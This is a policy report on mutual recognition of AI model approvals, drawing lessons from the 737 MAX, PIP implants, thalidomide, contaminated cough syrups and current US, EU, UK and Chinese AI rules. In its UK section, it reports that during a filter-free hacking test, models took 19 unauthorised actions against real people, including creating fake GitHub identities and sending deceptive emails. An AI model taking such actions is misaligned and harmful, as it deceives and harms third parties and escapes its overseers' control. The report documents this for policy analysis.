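The Gulfstream G800 is an American business jet that both the FAA and EASA certified in April 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump threatens Canada with aircraft tariffs, decertification over Gulfstream approvals*. Under the procedures, a new American jet that needs technical validation reaches European customers in these steps:

1. The manufacturer applies to the FAA for a type certificate and, through the FAA, asks EASA to validate it. The FAA classifies the application and sends EASA a description of the aircraft, its unusual features and the proposed ways of showing that it meets the rules.
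2. EASA acknowledges the application within 10 working days and asks for any missing information within 30.
3. EASA's specialists meet the manufacturer, normally with the FAA present. They settle which European requirements apply and complete the work plan.
4. EASA examines the points on its plan. The FAA checks everything else, including compliance with European requirements. EASA's pilots may fly the aircraft to get to know it, but not to repeat the FAA's tests.
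5. EASA informs the FAA that it has finished. The FAA completes its own certification and certifies that the design meets the European requirements.
6. EASA issues its own type certificate.
7. When a European customer buys one of the jets, the FAA issues an export certificate for that aircraft. The authority in the country of registration then issues a certificate of airworthiness.

A manufacturer can request validation during or after FAA certification. In a concurrent validation, the two authorities can settle differences before the design is final and issue their certificates at about the same time, as they did for the G800.

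Only the concurrent version would suit open weights. An aircraft with an American certificate can wait for a European one, and European airlines won't fly it in the meantime. With open weights, country B's testers would have to finish before country A's approval took effect.

### Who keeps an approved aircraft safe

A type certificate brings duties that last as long as the aircraft fly. Annex 8 makes the state of design responsible for resolving safety problems caused by the aircraft's design or production. Airlines and repair companies report defects, and the country of registration passes on those that may indicate a danger. The authority of the state of design then investigates. If it finds an unsafe condition likely to affect other aircraft of the same type, it issues an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct the condition.

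Each authority normally adopts the other's directives for the aircraft under its control. To help with this, the authority that wrote the directive tells the other how many aircraft are affected worldwide, whether parts are available, and the estimated labour and cost. In an emergency, it warns the other authority before publishing the directive.

The authorities can also disagree. If EASA believes an American aircraft needs a correction that the FAA has not ordered, it consults the FAA, which must explain any objection in writing. EASA can then go ahead alone after a call with the FAA's managers. Each country makes the final decision about the aircraft registered there.

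Any country can also keep an aircraft out of its airspace. Article 1 of the Chicago Convention, as reproduced in *Convention between the United States of America and other governments* (1944), recognises each state's "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over the airspace above its territory. In March 2019 many governments barred the Boeing 737 MAX from their airspace before the FAA grounded it.

Aviation authorities can accept a foreign approval partly because they expect to hear about defects and can order repairs. Open-weight models have no comparable system, since a corrected version does not replace the copies people have already downloaded. An AI authority would therefore need much more confidence in the original tests before accepting a foreign approval of open weights.

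### The Gulfstream dispute of 2026

On 29 January 2026, US President Donald Trump accused Canada in a social media post of refusing to certify the Gulfstream 500, 600, 700 and 800. Canadian Press' *Trump threatens tariffs, decertification on Canadian-made aircraft* (2026) quotes the post: "We are hereby decertifying their Bombardier Global Expresses, and all Aircraft made in Canada". The decertification would last until Canada certified the Gulfstreams. Trump also threatened a 50 per cent tariff on Canadian aircraft. Bombardier, which is based near Montreal, competes with Gulfstream in business jets.

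Taken literally, the post affected the 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft in service on the US register, including airliners and helicopters, according to data cited by Khaleej Times. The newspaper also pointed out that decertification is the FAA's job, so it was unclear how the president would do it. Travel Tomorrow reported that a White House official later said the threat covered only future deliveries. In the same article, John Gradek, an aviation expert at McGill University, said Canada was entitled to review the aircraft on their merits. Countries with bilateral agreements routinely do such reviews when they validate foreign designs.

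Canada's transport department said it wanted to settle the outstanding matters while protecting safety and keeping both markets open. The transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, denied interfering in certification but had been in touch with the manufacturers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026).

Canada issued type certificates for the G500 and G600 on 15 February, according to official documents cited in Bloomberg Government's *Canada Approves Some Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats* (2026). However, Gradek had said that both models already had Canadian certification. Canada certified the G700 and G800 on 23 February, 25 days after the threat and about ten months after EASA had certified the G800. This let the White House claim a win, according to Bloomberg Government's *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump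 Threats* (2026). The United States did not carry out its threat to decertify Canadian aircraft.

The timing suggests that the pressure worked, but it doesn't prove that Canadian engineers lowered their standards. The reviews may already have been nearly finished. On 12 February Bombardier's chief executive expected the approvals soon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bombardier Sees Gulfstream Nod in Canada Soon After Trump Threat* (2026).

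The threat itself is stronger evidence that governments can use recognition as a trade weapon. Trump threatened the Canadian aircraft's certificates to obtain approvals for American aircraft, and did not claim that the Canadian ones were unsafe. The EU-US agreement offers some protection against this because emergency measures must serve safety, and suspension requires consultations, written reasons and 30 days' notice. But it does not restrict a president's public statements, and in this case Canada certified the American aircraft within a month of Trump's statement.

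Governments could put similar pressure on an AI authority. If country A wanted a domestic developer's model released, it could threaten to stop recognising country B's approvals, or to restrict unrelated trade, until B dropped its objections. A treaty could require countries to publish a safety finding before withdrawing recognition. That would make a pretext easier to spot, although a small country that depended on A's market might still give way.

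## What has happened when a trusted authority was wrong or lenient?

Mistakes by trusted authorities over an airliner, a breast implant and a children's cough syrup have affected other countries. In an older case, a country benefited because its own regulator refused the sedative thalidomide, which dozens of other countries had allowed.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In June 2012 Boeing applied to the FAA and EASA for approval of the 737 MAX, the fourth generation of an airliner that first flew in 1967. In March 2017 the FAA certified the design and EASA validated it. The aircraft had a new software function, MCAS, which could lower the nose without any action by the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

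After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities to review the plane's certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, an automated flight control function, to judge Boeing's work on it independently. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, and it had delegated a high percentage of the work on the MAX. The reviewers did not object to delegation itself, since most aviation authorities use it. But the FAA office that oversaw Boeing may have had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had little experience with key parts of the design. The reviewers also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who made decisions on the FAA's behalf.

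Boeing changed MCAS while the FAA was certifying the aircraft. It first designed the system for tight turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. The safety analyses did not fully reflect these changes. From around early 2016, the draft manual for pilots no longer described MCAS, so the FAA board that assessed training needs did not fully know about it.

EASA's validation, which focused on new features and on differences between US and European rules, did not catch the problem. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) states that nobody had adequately presented MCAS to the agency as new or critical. Its engineers looked closely at the engines, the wing spoilers and the cockpit displays instead. A second authority can also miss a fault in a subject it has chosen to examine. EASA's engineers reviewed how Boeing had applied the wiring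 rules, but the agency's later investigation found that wiring for the tail controls had broken them.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 7 November, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if the nose kept dropping, and EASA endorsed it the same day. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing all 157 people on board. According to the preliminary accident report, the crew had carried out the emergency checklist but could not get the manual trim wheel to work. EASA had relied on the FAA's judgement twice, first on most of the design and then on the remedy.

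Other authorities had waited for the FAA twice, but this time they acted first. On 11 March, China told its airlines to stop flying the aircraft. The same day, the FAA informed foreign authorities that it was reviewing planned changes to MCAS. EASA suspended the aircraft's flights on 12 March, including those of foreign airlines into and out of the EU. Canada and the United States followed on 13 March.

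The review also found that Boeing's safety analysis, following FAA guidance, assumed pilots would act immediately to correct heavy control forces and made no allowance for differences in training between countries. American airlines could hire only pilots with 1,500 hours of experience, while some other countries required only a commercial licence for co-pilots. Even if the assumption had been right for American pilots, it might not have held elsewhere.

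EASA set its own conditions for letting the MAX fly again. According to EASA (2020), about 20 of its experts worked on the aircraft for about 20 months. In January 2021 the agency required new flight-control software, an alert on every aircraft for when the sensors disagreed, separated wiring, revised manuals and pilot training. Each aircraft also had to make a flight without passengers before returning to service. EASA banned the MAX from a class of high-precision approaches to airports because of its own simulator tests. It also recalculated the lowest height at which pilots could use the autopilot, allowing them one second to notice a fault instead of Boeing's half second.

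EASA's director said the agency had done its own flight tests and "did not rely on others", according to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*. But EASA's report says it relied partly on other authorities' tests for one type of failure, because the pandemic had limited access to Boeing's simulator, and planned to finish its own tests later. Even after losing confidence in the FAA's original work, EASA still found it useful to rely on other authorities for some tests.

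### Breast implants and an invented hip

No central agency in the EU approves most medical devices. A manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body, often a private company, that a member state has authorised to check devices. A certificate from any notified body lets the manufacturer sell the device throughout the EU. A manufacturer that expects trouble from a strict body can therefore go to a lenient one, which makes this the closest precedent for forum shopping over AI approvals.

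The German firm TÜV Rheinland certified breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). One certificate, dated March 2004, confirmed that the design documentation met the European directive's requirements. The Australian regulator, the TGA, had a copy on file. However, PIP was filling implants with a cheaper industrial-grade silicone that it had not declared.

The scandal emerged in 2010, after doctors noticed that PIP implants ruptured unusually often. About 300,000 women in 65 countries had received them, according to Jeanneaud (2013), a report for the news agency AFP. FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015) puts the figure at more than 400,000 women in 68 countries. In their *Preliminary Opinion on the safety of Poly Implant Prothèse* (2013), the European Commission's scientific advisers, SCENIHR, noted reports that the implants ruptured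 sooner and more often than other makes. Taking the implants off the market could not help women who already had them, many of whom had them removed as a precaution. The French regulator was still counting those operations in 2013 (ANSM, 2013).

French courts disagreed about how much TÜV was to blame. In 2013 a court in Toulon ruled that it had "neglected its duties of checking and vigilance", but an appeal court overturned that ruling in 2015. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* reports that the criminal courts found the firm was itself a victim of PIP's fraud. It also reports that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. TÜV has an interest in presenting the case this way. But the ruling is more troubling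 than negligence would be, because a notified body could do everything the law generally required without ever testing the gel, and every EU country would still accept its certificate.

In 2012 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested whether notified bodies would take on a product that should have alarmed them. Their reporters invented a metal hip joint, the Changi TMH, based on a real implant that its maker had recalled worldwide over safety concerns. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). The investigation concluded that some of the bodies cared more about attracting business than about protecting patients. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes one of the investigation's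 meetings, in a Seoul office block, with an organisation that offered to certify products for patients across Europe.

The investigation covered only fourteen bodies and relied on sales meetings rather than full assessments, so it is better evidence of the incentives than of how often a dangerous hip implant would have passed. *Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012) reports that a debate in the US Congress had produced two opposite descriptions of the EU system, one of them "slick and efficient". But a leaked FDA report, which Cohen (2012) discussed on the *BMJ*'s blog, listed unsafe or ineffective devices that the EU had approved.

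The EU replaced its device rules with Regulation 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021. It made four changes that bear on these cases:

- Every notified body had to apply for authorisation again. Experts from the European Commission and other member states now join the home country's authority in assessing it.
- A notified body must visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and test samples of their devices.
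- For the riskiest implants, an independent expert panel can give an opinion on the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence.
- A manufacturer may not apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment. It must also disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused.

The last rule is the most useful for AI. If several countries could each approve an open-weight release for all the others, a developer should at least have to tell each authority which others had already rejected the release. The regulation did not remove the underlying incentive, since manufacturers still choose and pay the notified body. Prescrire, a French journal on medicines, had criticised the Commission's proposal for this reason, arguing that conflicts of interest made notified bodies unfit for the task.

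### Thalidomide and an independent refusal

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in West Germany in 1957. People could buy it without a prescription, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The review *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that it reached 46 countries. It spread through commercial licences, not a recognition agreement. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* points out that the country where it started had no effective drug laws or regulatory oversight. Regulators who took the drug's popularity abroad as a sign of safety would have been relying on very little official review.

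The American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell thalidomide, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026). It was one of the first applications that Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, had to review. Under the law at the time, a drug could go on sale 60 days after the application unless the FDA objected, so a busy reviewer could have approved thalidomide by doing nothing. Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. The company pressed her constantly. It had five tons of the drug in American warehouses, according to Warsh (2018).

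Kelsey and her colleagues were initially concerned about serious gaps in the data on thalidomide, not birth defects. While the company tried to fill those gaps, she came across reports of serious side effects among European users. About a year after the application, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe malformations in babies. Warsh stresses that Kelsey belonged to a team that used new professional standards, a point often lost in accounts of one woman standing up to a drug company. This makes the case more useful to other regulators, since a country can copy standards more easily than it can count on finding an exceptional reviewer.

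Thalidomide damaged at least 10,000 children worldwide, about 5,000 of them in West Germany. Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug kept it off the US market, but the United States still had 17 known cases because Richardson-Merrell had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, supposedly for clinical trials, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. About 20,000 patients took them, including at least 207 pregnant women. An AI authority that could block a public release would face a similar problem if the developer had already given the weights to hundreds of outside testers.

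### Contaminated cough syrups

On 21 June 2022, a shipment of children's syrups from the Indian company Maiden Pharmaceuticals arrived in The Gambia. The syrups contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, industrial solvents that can destroy the kidneys. Manufacturers sometimes substitute diethylene glycol for more expensive ingredients. *Acute Kidney Injury Among Children Likely Associated with Diethylene Glycol–Contaminated Medications* (Bastani, Jammeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 29 September the health ministry had identified 78 children with suspected kidney injury, of whom 66 had died. A later WHO-led study, *Causes and risk factors for an acute kidney injury outbreak among children* (Bittaye, Byakika-Tusiime and colleagues, 2025), compared 63 sick children with 258 others and concluded that the contaminated medicines had caused the outbreak.

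The failures in India and The Gambia combined disastrously. Pulitzer Center's *How the WHO Leaves Poor Countries Exposed to Dangerous Indian Drugs* (2025) reports that Maiden had a certificate of good manufacturing practice from India's national regulator that did not cover these syrups. At least four Indian states had raised concerns about the quality of Maiden's syrups in the previous decade. The Gambia's medicines agency had not registered the syrups and only listed imports so that it could trace them in a recall. The country had no laboratory that could test them. At least five of the agency's staff also worked privately as supervising pharmacists for drug companies.

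After the deaths, India's health ministry said that importing countries usually test such products themselves. The Gambia, which gets about 90 per cent of its imported medicines from India, could not test them. Richer countries protected themselves better because they did not depend on Indian certificates alone. The FDA, for example, has offices in Delhi and Mumbai and sends its own inspectors into Indian factories.

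A kidney specialist at The Gambia's only teaching hospital alerted the health ministry on 26 July. The ministry advised people to stop using paracetamol syrup on 7 September and suspended all imports from Maiden on 4 October. The WHO issued a worldwide alert the next day, and health workers went door to door collecting the syrups. Other Indian-made syrups killed 20 children in Uzbekistan and 12 in Cameroon. Contaminated syrup was also to blame in Indonesia, where more than 200 children died, but it was not made in India, so a country can suffer the same disaster without relying on India.

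India now tests cough syrups before export, and The Gambia has required tests before shipment for all Indian medicines since July 2023. The problem has continued inside India, where more than 22 children died in Madhya Pradesh in an outbreak reported in October 2025, according to *Killer cough syrups, zero accountability* (Goyal and Raju, 2026). Indian authorities had suspended Maiden's licences and arrested three employees of Marion Biotech, another company linked to earlier deaths, but Marion had permission to resume most production by October 2023. Goyal and Raju therefore slightly overstate the case when they say that three such companies, including Maiden, had faced no consequences in India. In June 2026 India ended the sale of syrups without a prescription, according to The Week's *No more over-the-counter cough syrups as Centre tightens Drugs Rules* (2026), but this does little to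 prevent solvent contamination.

### Finding the error after release

In all four cases, people outside the approving body noticed the harm, and they noticed it only after the product was in use.

| Product | Time in use before withdrawal | What raised the alarm | What authorities could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | 22 months | Two similar crashes | Ground the aircraft and order repairs |
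| PIP implants | About six years after the 2004 certificate | Doctors saw unusually frequent ruptures | Stop sales and advise on removal |
| Thalidomide | Four years in West Germany | Researchers noticed clusters of malformed babies | End sales |
| Maiden syrups | 15 weeks | A doctor noticed a cluster of kidney failures | Ban imports and collect the bottles |

Independent authorities have helped both by refusing to approve a product and by halting the use of one already approved. Frances Kelsey at the FDA refused to approve thalidomide before its dangers were known, and China and the EU grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the American authorities did. Both kinds of independence are valuable for a physical product, but with open weights only a refusal before publication would do much good.

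The cases are weaker evidence against recognition agreements than they first appear. Only the device system made one body's approval automatically valid in many countries. EASA reviewed the MAX and still missed MCAS, so requiring a second review would not have been enough. Thalidomide spread without any agreement, and The Gambia relied on India because it had little choice. In all the countries these products harmed, nobody independent had examined the dangerous part. A second AI authority could fail as EASA did if it received only the developer's list of new capabilities or repeated only the first authority's tests.

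### Safe approvals and the cost of refusing

These failures are famous partly because they are unusual. According to the letter that accompanied the MAX review, the FAA's certification process played a major role in an exemplary safety record. Over five years, airliners worldwide had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and only one airline passenger had died in the United States in more than ten years. Most of those flights used aircraft that at least one authority had approved by relying heavily on another. The figures also reflect good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, so they cannot show how much recognition improved or reduced safety, but they do make it hard to argue that recognition is reckless in general.

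Refusals can also do harm. Congress tightened American drug law in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster. In the early 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell argued that the United States had fallen behind Britain in introducing useful medicines, a delay that became known as the drug lag. The FDA eventually approved even thalidomide, in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for a blood cancer, both times with strict controls to prevent its use in pregnancy.

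Stricter checks on devices also led to delays. By 2023, lawmakers feared shortages because so many older products were still waiting for certificates under the new EU regulation. They extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the rest.

The Gambia had more reason than most countries to ban Indian medicines, but its government kept buying them and required each shipment to be tested before it left India. A complete ban would have removed mostly sound medicines from pharmacies. By November 2024, Indian medicines made up 1,139 of the 1,803 products on the country's register.

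## Which AI approvals exist today that another country could recognise?

As of December 2026, hardly any government issues a document for an AI model that foreign regulators could read, question and accept, as they can with drug and aircraft approvals. Governments run tests, collect reports and sometimes delay a release. Of the main regimes, only China's includes something like a formal approval, and it covers public services such as chatbots, not the publication of weights.

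| Regime | What it produces | Prior approval? | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal | Confidential test results; possibly reports by outside auditors | Officially no | Reportedly exempt from the main review |
| European Union | The developer's own risk assessment, open to official inspection | No | Included |
| California and New York | Published company safety plans and incident reports | No | Included if the developer is large enough |
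| Illinois | The same, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No | Included if the developer is large enough |
| United Kingdom | Test results from a government institute | No | No special rule |
| China | A filing that a company needs before it offers a service to the public | In practice yes | Only when a company offers the model as a public service |

### The American review

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the nearest the US government has come to a regular review of models before release. It followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. The order's text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up this process:

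1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of hacking ability and set a threshold.
2. A developer asks whether the model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials.
3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
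4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that they can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

Developers take part voluntarily. The order also states that nothing in this process authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners. A company that runs a model on its own servers can give a few partners access before the public. A developer that publishes weights has no such stage unless it first shares them with selected users.

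Another country would get little from these tests. They measure only hacking ability, so a government worried that a model could help people make biological weapons would learn nothing about that risk. The order lets officials share assessments with developers and researchers but does not mention foreign governments. The Congressional Research Service also says the review could miss dangers if major developers did not take part, the criteria were too narrow or the period was too short.

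### The August framework and its exemption

The order left the details to a framework, which officials finished on 1 August and discussed with selected companies three days later. They do not plan to publish it, so outsiders know about it only from leaks. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the framework covers only closed models and exempts open-weight models made by US companies.

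According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's employees have limited access. Officials from several agencies take part, and no single office is in charge. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them.

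Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought it might not cover SpaceX and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could even volunteer a model. Some of these companies feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have the government's endorsement.

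The exemption may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 5 August that officials were thinking of ending it. A week later a White House official told WIRED that open models would probably come under the framework within months. Those that matched Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 would need testing before release. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed the interview in *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026). Officials were torn because both the lack of an endorsement and a test lasting up to 30 days could discourage American companies from making open models.

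Even a wider framework would have trouble reaching Chinese developers, because it relies on companies that want good relations with the US government. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to open models from Moonshot and Alibaba.

For recognition, the secrecy is at least as serious a problem as the exemption, because country B cannot compare its standards with a framework it cannot read. In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish the text, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. In October, *The Many Open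 Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it would obstruct even joint reviews like those drug regulators hold, because country B's testers could not see the model in time.

### Test agreements and outside auditors

The US Commerce Department has a separate testing centre that looks more like a partner for foreign authorities. Its early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release, but did not require anyone to publish the test results. In May 2026 the department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

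The centre's position then became less certain. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported that the June order gave the centre no role and that officials told it to take down the announcement of its new agreements. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A foreign authority that relied on the centre's tests would want to know that the centre's scientists could report an unwelcome result about an American company.

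Outside audits could also become useful to other countries. In September, six companies signed a nonbinding accord with the White House: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. A government task force on AI, chaired by the director of national intelligence, oversees it. The task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported. On 3 December it agreed deadlines with the companies, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

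| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and say which technical controls it will introduce and when |
| End of January 2027 | Put basic in-house standards for the controls into effect, and try to have independent directors meet to check that it is keeping its promises |

Nvidia is one of the main American developers of open-weight models, so the accord covers a company whose open models the August framework reportedly exempts. But the deadline applies only to hiring the auditors, and Stan points out that they have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also choose their own auditors, the same arrangement that gave Europe's notified bodies a reason to be lenient with device makers. Before relying on such an audit, country B would need to know what the auditor examined, who paid and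 whether the company could withhold the report.

### Does the United States already license AI models?

Critics across the political spectrum argue that it does. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the June order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also described it to Semafor as de facto licensing. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case, which rests mainly on the events of two months:

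- On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them.
- On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive said that the company had planned an open launch.
- On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.

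CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided this themselves. But a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases by private companies (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

The official denial has some legal support. The order says it does not create a licensing scheme, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit scheme with no basis in statute. But a developer that fears retaliation may obey an informal scheme without going to court. Industry executives told Ramkumar that bypassing the voluntary review would be risky, especially if safety concerns emerged afterwards.

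For the most powerful closed models, the critics are largely right, because a company that delays a launch at the government's request and goes ahead once officials agree has in effect received an approval. Officials have also begun to build the technical basis for a formal system. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order rules out an "FDA for AI" but creates the kind of benchmark such an agency would need.

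Even so, country B could not recognise a decision of this kind, because recognition requires some record of what the foreign authority examined and why it was satisfied. The Foundation for American Innovation argued in June that not even the administration knew what a company had to do to gain its consent. The three decisions also concerned closed models, whose developers could restrict access again if problems appeared. Country B would learn little about the danger of publishing GPT-5.6's weights from a decision to allow the model on OpenAI's servers.

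Congress could turn the informal system into one that foreign authorities could use. The Center for American Progress wants a law that would let the government temporarily restrict a model but require it to disclose its reasons and answer to the courts. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework. Other countries could rely much more on published criteria and reasoned decisions than on a phone call to a chief executive.

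### The European Union's duties for developers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, applies to open-weight models but does not make a developer wait for permission. It sets duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and stricter duties for those with "systemic risk". The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition. Under Article 55, it must then:

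- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against attack.

The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. A Chinese or American company that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU therefore has the same safety duties whether it publishes the weights or keeps them on its servers.

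These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter normally send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release it. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model is released.

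The Commission's strongest powers come later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The idea of a recall comes from product safety law, and a recall would do little about weights that have already been published.

Under Article 39 of the EU AI Act, a testing body in a non-EU country can do the work of an EU notified body if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets equivalent requirements. Recital 127, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, encourages the Commission to seek such mutual recognition agreements. Notified bodies check high-risk AI systems, including some that use biometric data to identify people and some built into medical devices. They don't check general-purpose models, so a foreign body authorised under Article 39 would have no open-weight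 releases to assess.

Even for high-risk systems, a foreign certificate would often be unnecessary, because developers of most stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, can check compliance themselves. Amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 also push most high-risk duties back from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

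To use Article 39 for open-weight models, the EU would first have to create an outside assessment of them and then let foreign bodies carry it out. The Article's structure would suit this well because it recognises a body's competence to apply EU rules. Most of the trade agreements in the OECD study take the same approach.

### Three American state laws

Some US states regulate large AI developers more openly than the federal government does. Their laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing.

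| Law | Takes effect | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks; reports of critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks; reports of critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar disclosures; annual independent audits from 2028 |

None of these laws requires a state official to approve a model. Their main duties apply to large companies. California and New York set the threshold at annual revenue of more than $500 million, so a small company could publish a powerful open-weight model and avoid most of the requirements.

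Country B needs no agreement to read a company's published framework and see what the company promises to do. If B accepted the framework as a safety finding, it would be trusting the developer to judge its own product. The Illinois audits are a better candidate for recognition because someone outside the company has to check whether it keeps its promises.

The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, so Illinois could not sign a formal mutual recognition agreement with a foreign government. But country B could decide in its own law to accept an Illinois audit as evidence, if it could see the full report.

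An annual audit is also limited because it examines a developer rather than each release. An audit finished in March could show that a company tests its models carefully and protects its unpublished weights well, but not whether a new model released in October was safe to publish. The nearest equivalent in drug regulation is a factory inspection.

### Britain tests, China files

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, produces test results that another government could use. It examines advanced models, mostly with their developers' cooperation. No law lets it demand an unreleased model or forbid a release, so its findings do not include a judgement on whether a model should be released.

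Such findings can be quite specific. In July 2026 the institute tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the models internet access and switched off important safety filters. Nolan reported that they took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. These included creating false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails.

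Both developers are American, so British officials are already examining foreign models. Testing without filters is also closer to the conditions of an open-weight release. Country B could rely on such a result while making its own decision, but it would first have to judge whether the test measured what B cares about.

China has the closest thing to an approval. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officials call this a filing, but they can refuse it.

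The checks focus on the content a service generates. TC260-003, a technical document that a Chinese standards committee issued in 2024, lists 31 risks, including challenges to the political system, discrimination and violations of privacy. The company must inspect its training data and test the model with at least 2,000 questions. Reviewers sample the answers, and at least 90 per cent of those sampled must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones.

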